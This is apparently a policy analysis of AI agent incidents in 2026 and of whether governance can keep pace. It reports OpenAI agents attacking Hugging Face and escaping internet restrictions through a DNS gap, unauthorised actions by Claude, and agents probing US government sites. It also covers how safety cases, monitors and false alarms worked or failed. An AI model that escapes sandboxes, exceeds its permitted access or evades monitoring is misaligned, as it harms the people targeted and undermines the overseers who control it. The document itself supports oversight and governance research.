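|---|---|---|
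| From OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach to its notice | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Median from an agent's first action to public disclosure | 70 days | 1.5 times |
| From the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents to its discovery | About 3 months | 1.7 times |
| From the signing of New York's law to its start | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| A rule that takes a year and a half to draft and bring into force | 18 months | 23 times |

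A warning that arrives after 70 days will often still be useful, because companies will still be running the same model or a close relative. A rule is more likely to be outdated by the time it applies. If lawmakers start drafting when agents can handle two-hour tasks, a rule that takes effect 18 months later will apply to agents that can handle tasks of about 45 hours. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

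The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

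Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from November, that METR finds the newest models harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

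Agents also do worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from two developers to estimate the length of task their agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

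Still, agents have improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. If Naam is right about the slower growth, the multiples in the table are too high for ordinary work. They may be too low for the companies furthest ahead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

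A horizon 23 times as long doesn't mean 23 times the risk, whatever the right rate. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that it was unclear how the growth corresponded to real-world impact. Risk depends on what an agent can access, how many copies are running, who is using them and which safeguards are in place. An agent with the right password can do serious harm in a short task. A 50 per cent success rate is good enough for an attacker who can try again, even though it would be too low for a payroll department.

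Safeguards that rely on an agent being unable to do something are the most affected as agents become more capable. AISI's decision to allow open internet access became unsafe for this reason. A list of permitted network addresses stays effective for longer, although a more capable agent is more likely to find a gap in it, as OpenAI's agent did in September.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Several developers held back training or releases in the second half of 2026.

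| Change | When it became public | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | 18 August | Its discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses some training | 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude, which Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 26 September | The escape of 20 September |
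| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Concerns among its own researchers |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei |

*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported OpenAI's first pause four weeks after the company disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had previously said it would not need a pause if everyone followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

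OpenAI paused a second time because a model had bypassed its internet restrictions. The company's safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's conclusion that the escape had exposed a gap in its network controls. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to close that route, and decided not to resume training the model.

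The second pause also shows a limit of information sharing. After the July breach, OpenAI had the full transcripts of how its agents got out, the staff to study them, and a two-week pause in the affected training. Its upgrades were still insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. Another developer with only a summary of the breach could hardly be expected to do better. Details of the DNS gap are more useful to others, because any company that runs agents in a sandbox can test its own filter for the same weakness.

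Most of the changes in the table came from a company's own discoveries. Anthropic's pause is the best example of a competitor's information changing what a developer did, though it did so indirectly. OpenAI's post of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests, and what it found led to the pause, which became public 41 days after the post.

Outsiders prompted other changes. OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework after researchers exposed its agents' posts on the German wiki, and a method for extracting models' hidden reasoning stopped working after independent researchers reported it to three developers. In June, a claimed jailbreak led the US government to force Anthropic's models offline. In these cases, the information reached developers through publication, a direct report or an official demand. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange may have prompted similar changes, but its members have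 not described any.

The causes of OpenAI's second pause, in late September, are harder to separate. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government sites. Transluce published its findings about the Education Department the same day. OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape its own monitors caught, but public pressure may have affected how broad the pause was.

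The working time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment also rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and OpenAI writes that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face breach. The figure measures effort, so it can't show whether the agents became safer.

### Alerts, AI analysis and agreed triggers

A machine-readable alert puts the facts in fixed fields, such as the model's version, the tool it used and the route it took, so software can compare them with the recipient's own systems. For something like the DNS gap, this could cut the time recipients take to notice and act on the alert from days to minutes. It would help less with a model that disregards evidence that its targets are real, because that isn't a setting software can check. It also wouldn't have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach.

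AI-assisted analysis could shorten detection and diagnosis. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. This suggests that agents can already do much of the initial sorting, but they fail at about one monitoring task in five, which is too often for them to make final decisions. They seem less suited to finding causes, which requires designing experiments that separate one explanation from another. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models had designed.

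Companies can reduce the delay between knowing and acting by agreeing on triggers. A company decides beforehand that it will tighten a certain safeguard if it receives a certain signal, so nobody has to argue for the change during an incident. OpenAI's safety case came close to this, because it stated the assumptions the run depended on and one of them had failed. But the company still had to decide how to respond, and about six days passed between the escape and the wider pause. A trigger could have stopped tool use for the same family of models on the first day.

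Signals from other companies could trigger smaller steps. If a competitor reports an escape through DNS, each recipient might restrict its own agents' requests to a short list of domains until it has tested its filter. That step is easy to undo if the report turns out to be wrong.

Triggers work best when they depend on something people can observe, such as a request that reached an outside server. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' November report and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.3 to 3 times, so careful readers could easily disagree. A trigger also needs a working switch, which OpenAI lacked on 20 September.

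### The cost of false alarms

Serious failures are rare, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. In an invented example, a developer monitors a million runs, and agents escape in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the escapes and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It raises about 1,090 alarms, of which 90, or 8 per cent, are real. Staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm.

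Whether to stop an agent at an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on the costs of stopping or carrying on. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C / (C + L). If a needless stop costs a developer $1,000 and an escape would cost $100,000, the run is worth stopping at any alarm with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. For a hospital that would lose $20,000 by suspending its agent and the same $100,000 from an escape, the threshold is about 17 per cent. An alarm that falls between the two thresholds would justify stopping the developer's agent but only a closer look at the hospital's.

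An exchange that tells all its members to stop at once therefore gives bad advice to some of them. It could instead send its estimate of p and let each member decide based on its own costs. The members would also have to count harm to outsiders as part of L, which a company has little reason to do unless it is liable for that harm.

A developer that holds back a frontier model can lose some of its lead over competitors. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The June takedown also hurt defenders, who lost access to Anthropic's models for 18 days.

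### Whether governance can keep up

The Trump administration sees no need for new restraints. According to Condon, Trump told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. The Indian Express lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks among those who argue that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe.

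There is a good case for this view. The incidents so far have done little known damage, and developers paused training without any law requiring it. A rule written for today's agents may fit badly by the time it takes effect, and a slowdown in one country could let another take the lead. Naam's figures also suggest there may be more time than the benchmark trends imply. However, the damage was small partly because of luck, since a single maintainer's refusal kept malicious code out of a public project during AISI's tests. The administration also hasn't avoided restraints entirely. It took Anthropic's models offline in June and agreed with China to share information on AI dangers.

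Others would rely on sharing followed by quick voluntary changes. Developers have the logs and can change a network rule the same afternoon, while a legislature needs months. Amodei has long argued that good practices spread because recruits and customers favour the companies that adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's search within two days of OpenAI's disclosure supports the argument, as does OpenAI's 12-day framework. But OpenAI had adopted no such framework before outsiders exposed the wiki posts, and Amodei no longer thinks voluntary action is enough. He reasons that one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

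Supporters of legal duties and independent investigation base their case on developers' conflict of interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. The best support for this position is METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

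Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but an examiner with legal powers could see it without publishing it. The weakness of this approach is that an examiner may take months, as Anthropic did over AISI's test, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

For that reason, some people want slower development or limits set in advance. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. His November essay proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. The law would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer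 could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Some critics think this is too little. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He believes AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, which Mother Jones describes as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. His argument for a pause doesn't depend entirely on that forecast, because nobody would get the chance to learn from the incident report if a failure were irreversible.

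Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic has really delayed the start of its next model by six weeks. Outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, before presenting it as a safety measure in November. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be genuine, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but Anthropic still decides by itself when the work is good enough to continue.

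Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build more capable ones. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent in 14 days and by 40 to 70 per cent in 60 to 90 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A 14-day wait would have ended before either company knew anything was wrong, and a 90-day wait would have been long enough only for the Medicare breach. A waiting period would be more useful if it could not end until the developer had searched the new model's logs and let an outside examiner check the search.
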